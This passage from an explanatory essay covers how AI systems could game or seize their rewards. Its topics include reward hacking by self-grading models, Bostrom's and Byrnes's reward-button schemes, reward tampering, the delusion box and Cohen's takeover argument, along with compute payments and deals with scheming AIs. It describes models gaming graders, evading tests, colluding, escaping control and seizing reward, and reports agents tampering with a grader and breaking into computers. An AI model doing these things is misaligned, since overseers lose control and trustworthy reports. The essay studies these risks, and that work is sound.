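He et al. say a model has *collapsed* when its own reward agrees with the correct one less than 1 per cent of the time. When rewarded by majority vote, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B at about update 200. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained on another model's reasoning, the two rewards agreed more than 80 per cent of the time throughout the run.

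The researchers conclude that the timing of the collapse depends on how well a model's confidence matches its correctness at the start, not on engineering choices. This is slightly exaggerated, because smaller batches and larger votes made the collapse happen sooner, though they left the ranking of seven models about the same.

He and colleagues found that models that took longer to collapse also improved more when trained on correct answers. A deliberately short and unstable run could therefore help a developer choose which model to train, using less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. They say this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse by comparing the model's rewards with correct ones.

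Whether a model collapses also depends on the amount of training data. Models trained on 512 or more problems collapsed within 600 updates, but those trained on 32 or 128 did not. The researchers repeated the runs with 32 and 512 problems three times and got the same results. They suggest that a model can memorise a few answers with small, local changes, whereas hundreds of problems force it to change its general behaviour. The model trained on 32 problems had indeed moved about half as far from its original behaviour as the one trained on 512.

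This makes the method useful for *test-time training*, in which a developer adapts a model to the particular questions it has to answer. Training a model on the 40 problems from one mathematics competition improved its accuracy on those problems and on another competition, without a collapse.

In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of these wrong answers, yet it improved on other problems. The wrong answers cannot have taught it any mathematics, so it may have improved by learning to present its answers better, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The improvement was useful, but the reward was not measuring what the developer wanted.

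### A repair from October 2026

Zhao and colleagues had already seen one way to exploit self-certainty. When they used a fixed copy of the original model to calculate the reward, the model being trained learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, because the easy extra text raised its average certainty. Around the hundredth update, its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when they calculated the reward with the current version of the model, which kept updating during training. They concluded that updating the grader in this way prevents reward hacking.

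Lu and colleagues found that a model's self-certainty can rise while its accuracy falls. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, using the current model to calculate the reward. Between updates 30 and 80, its average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy fell from 73.4 per cent to zero. In another example, a model had to find the divisors of 284. After long training, it correctly worked out that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list, checked the list repeatedly and gave the wrong answer. Its self-certainty was higher than when an earlier version answered correctly.

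Lu and colleagues suspected that average certainty was too coarse a measure, since an answer can have a high average and still contain very uncertain passages. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback, sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain, then averages the certainty in ten windows of 100 tokens, spread from the top of this ranking to the bottom. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows. An answer that beats at least three quarters of the others gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips a question if every remaining answer has the same reward.

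After one pass through the training problems with the new method, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3 per cent on 12 tests of mathematics and science, up from 39.2. The best version trained with Intuitor reached 43.5, and training on correct answers reached 43.8. The new method's accuracy on its own training batches fell from 75.2 per cent in the middle of the run to 71.1 at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6 to 24.6.

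Simply training on fewer answers did not have this effect. When the researchers ran Intuitor but discarded 40 per cent of the answers at random, accuracy still fell from a peak of 72.7 to 15.1 per cent. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most confident answers and 0 to the others also ended in collapse.

The repair clearly delays the decline, but these runs lasted only 115 updates, whereas He and colleagues' most stable setting lasted about 1,000 before collapsing. Lu and colleagues do not claim to prove that their method is stable. The reward also still depends entirely on confidence. If a model is more confident in a wrong answer than in the right one at every level of the ranking, the wrong answer wins in all ten windows.

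### Easier checks and outside checks

Self-grading is less dangerous when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking one requires only a little arithmetic. They had a model solve puzzles and judge its own solutions as right or wrong, and used its judgements as the reward.

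Around update 200, the model began to exploit its own checking, and the reward became less accurate. The reward's accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. The same model did much worse with an entropy reward. A version tuned to follow instructions improved from above 60 per cent to above 80 per cent. Africa and Ting's models also inflated their grades less on film reviews than on summaries. Both experiments suggest that a model's judgement is a safer reward when the task has a clear right answer.

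He and colleagues place more hope in checks that do not rely on the model's opinion, such as running a program or having software verify a mathematical proof. These checks do not become less reliable as the model changes, but they can be incomplete. The reward hackers that learned to edit test files show that the model must also be unable to tamper with the program.

There is no comparable program for kindness or honesty. Rewarding a model for confidence in its own moral judgements could make it surer of whatever view it started with, and a developer would have no answer key to check that view against.

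## Rewards that people hand out: buttons and secret tokens

A program that checks answers can test only what someone thought to write into it, but a person can look at the work before deciding whether to give a reward. When people give the rewards, premise 4 holds only if they can withhold a reward until the system has earned it.

### Bostrom's button and tokens

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses several "incentive methods" for controlling an AI far more capable than people. In one, the AI's final goal is that a red button in a command bunker stays unpressed. Its owners leave the button alone as long as the AI serves them. The button could be made of Play-Doh, because the AI objects to the pressing itself, not to anything the pressing would cause. The AI only has to believe that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it cooperates than if it rebels, and never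 has to find out whether anyone pressed it.

An AI strong enough to capture the bunker could guard the button better than its owners would. Bostrom's refinement therefore uses something that people can destroy. *Cryptographic reward tokens* are secret numbers that the designers generate before they build the AI. Each number is the key to a cipher, and the designers build the ciphers into the AI's motivation system but keep the keys from it. The AI can check at once whether a number fits, but it can find the right number only by guessing. A key of 256 binary digits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all. The AI therefore cannot forge a token unless the cipher has a flaw it can discover.

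The AI might instead rewrite the part of itself that checks the keys so that any number would pass. This would gain it nothing if it wants genuine keys, just as a coin collector gains nothing by forgetting how to spot fakes. But if it wants the signal that the checker sends, the encryption would not stop it from getting that signal without a genuine key.

The owners store the keys securely, hand them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to take them. Computing time would be harder to withhold, because the AI could get it elsewhere.

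### When cooperation pays

Bostrom proposes limiting how much utility the AI can get from tokens. The first token provides 99 per cent of all the utility it can ever have, the second provides 99 per cent of what remains, and so on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first three tokens are worth 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.000099. Each token is worth 99 times as much as all later tokens combined, so the AI has little reason to risk the next token for a million later ones.

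Bostrom then supposes that the AI always sees at least a 2 per cent risk of losing the next token if it defects, and a risk below 1 per cent if it cooperates. He concludes that a utility-maximising AI "would always cooperate".

This is very nearly right. Take the case least favourable to cooperation, in which a cooperative AI never gets another token after the first, and a rebellious one gets all the later tokens for certain:

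- Cooperating is worth just over 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.
- Defecting is worth at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9802.

Defecting can therefore be worth up to 0.0001 more than cooperating. Bostrom's conclusion also requires that a cooperating AI can expect at least a small share of the later tokens. A 2 per cent chance of receiving the second token would be enough, since it adds about 0.0002.

The calculation also assumes that each token has its own fixed value, so later tokens cannot make up for losing the first. If value depended only on how many tokens the AI had received, an AI that lost one and then seized the rest would still end up with nearly all the value.

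The scheme is weakest where it depends on two risks, that people won't hand over the reward and that the AI will fail to seize it. Bostrom points out that the AI may not trust people, who might change their minds, demand more, become incapacitated or fail to notice that it has done its part. Suppose the AI puts the first risk at 5 per cent and the risk of failing to seize the next token at 2 per cent. Cooperating is then worth at most 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 0.9505, while defecting is worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702. Greater capability would make the AI better at seizing tokens without making its owners more reliable. Bostrom also worries that people may not be able to tell whether the AI's work is really in their interest, which is premise 3 again.

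Bostrom also mentions that the AI might be unable to rule out that it is in a computer simulation. A chapter summary published by the think tank IEET lists this among the reasons to doubt incentives, but Bostrom writes that it might make them more workable.

### Training a system to want a button

All of this assumes that a designer can give an AI a chosen goal. Steven Byrnes, who quotes Bostrom's proposals in *Reward button alignment* (2025), thinks they are dated because researchers now know how hard it is to install a goal. Nobody can train an AI so that one desire makes up exactly 99 per cent of its utility. It would also be hard to train an AI to want a lump of Play-Doh to stay unpressed, since nothing happens to the AI when someone presses it.

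Byrnes considers a cruder plan that might actually produce the desire. The designer connects the reward function of a "brain-like" AI, the kind of planning agent whose desires a learning process keeps editing, to a physical button on a wall. The designer then promises to press it in return for work. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug and gives these conditions for getting the AI hooked:

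- The AI already understands the world fairly well, for example from watching videos.
- Other drives, such as curiosity, are much weaker than the reward from the button, or the designer has switched them off.
- The AI can see the button being pressed, perhaps on a video feed, so that it links the reward to that event.
- It experiences a few presses, because hearing about the button is not enough.
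- The designer keeps every promise to press it, so that the AI comes to trust the offer.

A few presses should be enough to make the AI want someone to press the button, just as one delicious meal can send a person back to a restaurant, even if they have to work out a new bus route to get there. Byrnes distinguishes this from wanting reward itself, in the way that wanting to eat when hungry is different from wanting whatever eating does in the brain.

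Byrnes claims that a designer can deliberately make an AI want its reward button pressed. This is compatible with Turner's argument that a robot rewarded for binning trash won't necessarily care about the button. In Byrnes's plan, the AI doesn't care about the trash and bins it only because someone has promised to press the button.

### What the button could buy

Byrnes imagines an owner who gives the AI a bank account with $100,000 and offers to press the button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner waits a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for crimes or anything else suspicious. The owner alone decides what counts as suspicious. The owner needs no special skill at supervising AI, and the delay also gives the police and the public time to discover problems.

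This works only while the AI has no easier way to get the button pressed. Byrnes admits that an AI able to make $1 billion by itself could probably also find a way to manipulate its owner, and suggests that anyone who finds the example implausible imagine a smaller project, such as a successful app.

The owner could offer to press the button in exchange for a better method of alignment, so that the button has to work only until the AI invents that method. But the AI might produce a convincing but wrong plan, and human experts already disagree strongly about which plans are good. The owner could have two copies of the AI debate the plan and reward the winner. Byrnes finds this more promising than it sounds, but expects it to fail because both copies would gain more by working together to seize the buttons.

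It is hard to predict what such an AI would do after gaining power. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they wanted to, or build a robot to press it. It would probably also want to get rid of anyone who could interfere. Byrnes considers splitting the secret tokens among several people, so that a minimum number of them must approve each reward, but thinks this is only slightly better than a button on a wall. He calls the idea "a terrible plan" but analyses it because people will be tempted to try it.

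In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability. Deliberately getting them to seek reward might make them less likely to scheme for long-term goals, especially if they cared only about reward in the current episode.

In another variant, the owner hides the button from the AI. After the AI sends an email, the owner pauses the AI, reads the email and assigns a score, and the AI resumes with the reward already in place. To the AI, sending a good email feels satisfying. Byrnes expects this to fail too, because the AI would learn to value seeming to do well and to dislike getting caught. It might send a copy of itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

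Byrnes also asks whether the button would be cruel. Getting a person addicted to a drug and offering it only in return for obedience would clearly be wrong, and Byrnes expects brain-like AIs to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness. The comparison is imperfect, because a designer might be able to make the AI enjoy button presses without suffering when the button isn't pressed. Byrnes still dislikes the idea, but takes some comfort that the arrangement could not last long.

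### Paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study when an agent has a reason to interfere with its reward. They draw *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. However capable the agent is, it can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. Even when such a path exists, the diagram alone is not enough to establish that the agent has a reason.

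In a diagram of Byrnes's button, one path runs from the AI's action to the owner's opinion, then to the button press and the reward. Good work leads to reward through this path, but so do flattery, threats and a forged bank statement. The designer cannot remove the path without also removing the incentive to work.

Other paths are easier to remove. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid in which a user wants the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the reward program mistakenly values rocks instead. The program corrects itself if the agent passes the user's square. The agent can also step on two other squares that switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. Its behaviour depends on how it evaluates its plans:

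| How the agent evaluates plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes to itself | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, as if it would never change | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| By its best estimate of what the user wants | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |

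An agent that judges future outcomes by its present reward function gains nothing by making a future one more generous. For the same reason, an AI whose goal is genuine tokens would not tamper with its checker. But if such an agent foresees that a new reward function would change its behaviour, it will protect its present one, even if that one is a mistake.

The agent in the third row avoids this by planning as though it would keep its present goals, so it neither seeks correction nor resists it. This is guaranteed only under certain conditions, one of which is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the reward function and would cooperate only with agents that had a certain goal, the agent might want to change its own goal. The agent in the fourth row wants information about the user's wishes and could interrogate the user by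 force to get it. Its designer also has to specify correctly how the user's behaviour reveals those wishes.

The agent can also feed the reward function false input without changing the function itself, for instance by taping pictures of diamonds to its own camera. One remedy is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the camera image, because an agent that predicts its observations well has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are. This helps only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

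Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, which is a reason not to rely on a vault of secret keys. Their own designs are more principled, but they require a designer who can choose how the agent evaluates its plans. Developers have much less control over this when they train a large neural network.

### The delusion box

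In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau give an ideally intelligent agent complete control over its own senses. Everything it observes, including its reward, first passes through a *delusion box*, which the agent can program as it likes. A reward-maximising agent can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from working honestly if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Working honestly is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

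P > 1/(2 − r̄)

A warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.8 a step from careful work would switch to cheating once it was more than 83 per cent sure, and one that earns 0.5 would switch at 67 per cent. The higher the average reward for honest work, the more certain the agent has to be, but if that average is below 1, it will still cheat when it is certain enough. A model that grades itself has the same weakness, although here the agent first has to discover that it can set the score.

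Ring and Orseau compare three other agents. The goal-seeking agent uses the box to feed itself observations that look like success, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to make its observations predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent makes no lasting use of the box, because it can learn little about the outside world from a program it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau's second result suggests that an agent is not harmless just because it gives itself a perfect score. They let the environment change the agent's code, and suppose that the altered agent would receive no reward. An optimal reward-maximiser with a delusion box then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because its reward stays at 1 as long as its code stays intact. Their agents are too idealised to run on any real computer, and they offer many of their results as arguments, not formal proofs.

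### Testing where the reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an agent would have good reason to look for something like a delusion box. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward.

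Two theories fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward could be the number on the magic box or the number that reaches the camera. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the first theory. Its best long-term plan is then to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from ever interfering. This happens even though the magic box has no flaws, so a perfect solution to premise 3 would not prevent it.

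The argument rests on six assumptions about the agent:

1. It forms theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of testing them.
3. It does not start out overwhelmingly convinced that reward comes from the box.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
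6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

A small calculation shows how much depends on assumptions 3 and 4. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 a step, could earn 1 a step by controlling the camera, and loses one step's reward by running the test. If it assigns the camera theory a probability of 1 per cent, the test has an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each remaining step, which makes up for the lost 0.6 after 150 steps. If it assigns the theory a probability of one in a billion, that takes 1.5 billion steps. Cohen thinks a chess program would assign a probability roughly that low, because "winning earns reward" is a far simpler theory than one involving a computer on planet Earth. A system that already has to understand cameras and computers for its job would assign the camera theory a much higher probability.

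If the assumptions hold, deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity", as Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder.

### Objections to the argument

One interviewer suggested holding up the sheet of paper a few times during training and signalling to the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that if the signal came from a button, for example, the agent could adopt a slightly longer theory, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Longer theories are less plausible, so many such tricks might eventually lead the agent to drop the camera theory, but Cohen does not know whether that would work.

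Cohen replies to Turner that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games must learn what each game requires from something it observes, such as the score, and that it can interfere with whatever it treats as evidence about its goal. Cohen also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. This reply is convincing for an agent built to maximise an observed number. But a trained network might use the score to learn a game's rules without pursuing the score itself, much as a new employee can learn the job from a manager's reactions without wanting to manipulate the manager.

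Another objection is that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet few people try to maximise it. Cohen argues that this is because evolution is slow and acts only on what really happens. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world can use simulated cases in advance. Some current algorithms do this, but the usual reinforcement learning for language models reinforces only answers that the model actually writes.

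Cohen thinks adding AI guards would not help much. If the guards also want reward, a more capable system can offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they have no reason to refuse. Byrnes's two debaters have the same problem.

### Making one of the assumptions false

Designers could make assumption 4 fail by building a *myopic* agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future. In the example above, an agent that looked five steps ahead would not bother with the test. But the time limit has to be secure. Cohen points out that an agent with an hour to earn reward might find a way to break the clock in an hour and a half.

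In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher David Lindner describes a related training method called MONA, which his team tried on programming problems designed as a small-scale model of reward tampering. An overseer scores the agent's steps, and training does not make a step more likely if the overseer scores it below the alternatives, even if that step would have helped the agent tamper later.

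To make assumption 5 false, Cohen proposes sealing a human operator in a room with the AI. The AI can only display text, and it maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. It could still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would have no incentive to give the operator a plan to carry out afterwards. If sensors detect a possible leak, the episode ends early.

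A pessimistic agent might also be safe. It considers many plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result any of them predicts. Nobody has seen what follows when an AI seizes its own reward, so at least one model should predict a bad result.

Developers already use a milder safeguard, penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, 2025) shows theoretically that this penalty can stop being reliable for an advanced agent if the original behaviour comes from a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. Experiments with a language model gave some evidence that the problem could matter in practice, although present systems are too weak to show it fully.

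These restrictions also limit what an owner can get an AI to do by offering a reward. An AI that cares only about the next hour has no reason to accept Byrnes's billion-dollar offer, because the reward comes at least a year later. An AI in a sealed room can only give advice about making the money.

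## Paying AI systems in computing resources

Bostrom's secret tokens are valuable only to an AI that wants them, and nobody knows how to reliably make an AI want them. Computing resources, or *compute*, may not have this problem, because an AI can use compute to pursue almost anything it already wants. Several researchers therefore suggest paying AI systems in compute for good work, or for admitting that they have goals their developers did not intend.

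### How payment differs from a training reward

Training uses a reward to adjust a system's weights, whereas payment in computing resources changes what the system can do next without changing its weights. If a warehouse robot earns an hour of processor time, it can use the hour to plan routes, run a copy of itself or work on something its owner didn't anticipate.

*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* explains why developers might need to pay AIs as well as train them. A developer can reward or penalise behaviour in training only after detecting it. If an AI secretly sabotages safety research, the developer may find out years later, when retraining that AI is pointless. A promise to pay for honest work could still influence the AI while it does the research, as long as someone can eventually check the work. Training also works badly for getting confessions, because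 rewarding the statement "I am misaligned" would teach AIs to say it whether or not it was true.

Paying an AI works only if it understands the offer, believes it and has some use for what it would receive. Compute is a promising currency because it is useful for a wide range of goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists resources, information and better thinking among the things that increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels and one whose goal is to make paper clips could both use an hour of computing time to plan.

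In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers could pay an AI even if nobody understands its goals. People who worry that an AI will go rogue to get freedom and resources already assume that it wants those things, so it should also be possible to offer them. Carlsmith's examples include limited control over a secure computing cluster, a say in what happens to future copies of the AI, and control over the rest of its training. Developers could also ask the AI what it wants, if they have reason to trust its answer.

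The argument does not cover a reward-seeker that cares only about its score on the current episode, because it has no use for processor time tomorrow. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the more general claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. If Thorstad is right, there is less reason to fear that AIs will seize resources or to expect that they will work in exchange for them.

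Carlsmith describes an AI's choice as a comparison between its best cooperative option and its best rogue one. Payment can lead the AI to cooperate if it wants what people offer, believes it will receive it, and gains more from the offer by cooperating than by going rogue. The AI must also be unable to take much more for itself, and people must be willing to give the amount required.

### Programs that evolved for processor time

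Researchers were rewarding programs with processor time long before it was possible to offer a program a deal. Avida, a software system from the 1990s, contains short programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors. Copying takes processor time, so a program that gets more of it leaves more descendants.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, gave programs extra processor time for performing any of nine logic operations on numbers they received. The programs descended from an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any logic operations. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of binary digits and writes a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write took 19 instructions.

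The EQU operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which programs received extra computing time only for performing EQU, and it never evolved. Simpler operations had supplied the parts that later programs combined to perform EQU, and without a reward for those operations, the parts weren't there to combine.

Extra processor time affected the behaviour of Avida programs through selection, because the programs that received it copied themselves faster. No program wanted processor time or knew that it existed. Compute can therefore work as an incentive even if premise 2 is false and the system does not want its reward.

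Avida also had an unusually good grader, since a computer can check a logic operation exactly, but the programs still evolved ways around other tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Avida researcher Charles Ofria tested mutants in a separate environment to remove those that copied themselves too quickly. The programs evolved to detect the test and stop copying themselves until it was over.

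### When selection favours helping people

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply similar reasoning to commercial AI. They define an *instance* as a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that share a policy, such as a family of models from one developer, form a *lineage*. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance earns money and attention that make m new instances possible.

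A self-directed instance spends everything on replication. An aligned instance spends a share c of what it earns on a service to people, who may respond with extra hardware, data or money. This reward is large enough to finance mB further instances. People give it to an aligned instance with probability s and, by mistake, to a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. On average, each kind of instance produces:

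aligned: m(1 − c + sB)

self-directed: m(1 + (1 − s)B)

The aligned kind does at least as well when sB − c is no smaller than (1 − s)B, which simplifies to

rB ≥ c, where r = 2s − 1

The number r measures how accurately people aim their rewards. It is 1 if they never make a mistake and 0 if they do no better than chance. If r is above 0 and the condition holds, selection favours complete alignment. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds the cost to the helper.

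Suppose a group of AI instances normally has enough computing resources to create 100 new ones. Providing aligned service uses up the resources for 10 of these, and the reward provides enough for 20 more. If people identify aligned conduct correctly 90 per cent of the time, an aligned group can create 108 instances on average, and a self-directed group, which does not provide the service, can create 102. If people are right only 60 per cent of the time, the figures swap, and selection favours the self-directed group. A generous reward can therefore fail if people cannot reliably tell which groups deserve it.

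General benefits to humanity do not give an aligned lineage an advantage either. If its work makes people richer and they buy more AI of every kind, its competitors gain just as much without making the same sacrifice. The reward has to go specifically to the lineages that behaved well.

Selection can still favour some alignment when the reward doesn't cover the cost of helping people. A faulty update or a power failure can hit every copy of a model at once, and people may prefer to restore the models that have helped them, so alignment works as insurance against such shocks. If a shock occurs in 2 per cent of cycles, helping people costs 10 per cent and restoration is the only reward, selection favours helping people at most 20 per cent of the time. The incentive disappears once a lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, however accurately people choose which models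 to help.

People also need a reason to keep choosing carefully. Checking an AI's conduct takes effort from one person, while everyone may benefit from the better behaviour that results. Lo and Zhao show that when everyone shares the benefits equally, selection among people eliminates those who make the effort. The auditor in Agarwal and colleagues' model stopped checking for a similar reason.

These results come from equations and simulations, and nobody has measured r, B or c for a real AI system. In this analysis, an AI also inherits its policy, whereas developers deliberately change policies between models. A developer that sees customers abandon a dishonest model can retrain it long before natural selection would remove it. But r still matters, because developers also depend on customers who can tell honest models from dishonest ones.

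### Taking compute away

Developers could also withhold compute from systems that misbehave. Lo and Zhao add a penalty that removes a share π of the new instances of any system that evaluators judge to be self-directed. Besides obeying or accepting the penalty, a system can now put on a display of good behaviour or escape to computers that people do not control. In their example, real alignment costs 10 per cent of growth, display costs 15 and escape costs 20, and evaluators misjudge 10 per cent of the systems that do neither. The growth of each kind, relative to a system with no costs or penalties, is:

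| Penalty | Self-directed | Aligned | Display | Escape |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Alignment gives the fastest growth only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. A smaller penalty is too weak to matter. With a larger one, an aligned system loses more through serving people and being occasionally falsely accused than it would have lost by putting on a convincing display. If evaluators never made mistakes, the aligned system would grow at 0.90 under any penalty, always faster than a system that put on the display.

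Real AI systems have behaved in ways similar to both display and escape. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The 2026 proposal *httpi* would build penalties of this kind into the internet. Secure websites already prove their identity to visitors. Under *httpi*, visitors would have to prove theirs too, and every identity would trace back to a person or to the shareholders of a business. Each person could make a limited number of requests for free, and businesses would have to leave a deposit. Visitors and websites would both keep logs. After a complaint, several AIs would bet on what a human judge would decide, and real judges would settle some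 of the cases to keep the AIs honest. The losing side could forfeit its deposit or have its request limit lowered, perhaps to zero.

According to one argument, fines would affect even an AI that does not care about them, because less money means less compute. This is the same mechanism as in Avida, except that processor time goes to AIs that behave well.

Commenters were unimpressed, and one objected that society punishes only a tiny fraction of human misconduct and that people haven't destroyed the world mainly because individuals are too weak to do it. The same commenter said the plan assumes reliable identities, perfect judgements and punishments without side effects. The author replied that some services already verify identity in this way, that others are developing automatic courts, and that the protocol could require more identification and logging where an AI could do more damage.

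This reply shows that parts of the system could exist, but not that its judgements would be accurate enough. Limiting requests also doesn't fully limit compute. An AI running on its owner's hardware could keep thinking with a request limit of zero, and with a stolen identity it would be able to keep acting as well. The proposal may be more useful for making AI companies and their customers responsible for damage, since they have money to lose.

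### Deals with AIs that may be misaligned

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a possible explicit offer to an AI that secretly has its own long-term goals but cannot yet take over. In return for payment, the AI would stop sabotaging safety work, demonstrate how it is misaligned, and report security flaws or any secret signals it uses to collude with other AIs.

The developer would pay by donating to a foundation, with the money reserved for that AI. Trustees would represent the AI's interests, but could not do anything illegal or dangerous. The AI might ask them to buy computing power for it to think about its own values, or to run copies of it in a data centre with inputs it had chosen. It could spend part of the money once the developer had confirmed some of its cooperation. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools to judge its conduct.

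The foundation is necessary because an AI is not a legal person and cannot sue a developer that breaks a promise. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs some of the legal rights that corporations have, including the right to make contracts. They argue that under present law humans and AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, even though the conflict would do great harm. An AI that can own things and enforce agreements has more to lose from such a conflict.

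The other party to a deal may be hard to identify. A developer might reach an agreement in one conversation with a model that is also running in thousands of others, which have no record of it. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the agreement, so that every copy learns about it. This could work for a model with stable goals. But a model might scheme in some contexts and behave well in others, and the version that agreed to the deal might have no influence over the version expected to keep it.

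A deal could also work without appealing to an AI's self-interest. *A very simple model of AI dealmaking* distinguishes two effects that add together. An offer gives an AI more to gain by complying, and it may also make the AI more disposed to comply for other reasons. People usually think it is worse to betray someone who has made them a fair offer, and an AI that learned from human writing may have picked up the same attitude.

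### What happened when researchers made offers

In May 2025, Finlinson and West offered a total of $100 to models that would report their own misalignment (*Making deals with AIs*, 2025). They made the offer five times to each of 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model had to say whether it was misaligned, give evidence and explain how it would like to use its share.

Only two models, both from Google, claimed to be misaligned. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so all five times, mentioning that it makes things up and can write propaganda. It also described its interest in the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. Gemini 2.0 Flash claimed to be misaligned once, saying that people could prompt it to produce biased content. Finlinson and West called these flaws valid but relatively minor and divided the money equally among the six reports, about $17 each.

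Gemini 2.0 Flash's request was for computing resources to test itself for bias. Finlinson and West ran a standard test of stereotypes and found that the model preferred the stereotyped answer in 68 per cent of cases. A score of 50 per cent would mean no bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro's request was for donations to alignment research, and the researchers sent the money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which appeared in three of the model's answers.

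The request for compute is weak evidence that the model wanted any. The prompt had listed credits for running the model or some other computation as a possible use of the money. The model requested compute only once, for a purpose its developers would approve of. In earlier trials, Finlinson and West had added a note saying that this was a test and that nobody would really pay. The models seemed to behave much the same, so the reward probably didn't cause their answers.

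Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving them. In one version, they also offered up to $4,000 for causes of the model's choice if it objected. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the objection to Fish, so being heard seems to have mattered more to this model than being paid.

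Neither experiment tested an AI known to have hidden goals, and the models are now several generations old. The experiments are mainly useful for showing that people could make an offer to an AI and keep their word. Transformer also mentions anecdotes in which Claude drew fractals when free to spend tokens as it liked. A better test of compute as payment would let models choose between processor time and other rewards, then check whether they worked harder for the reward they chose.

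### The danger of giving an AI more compute

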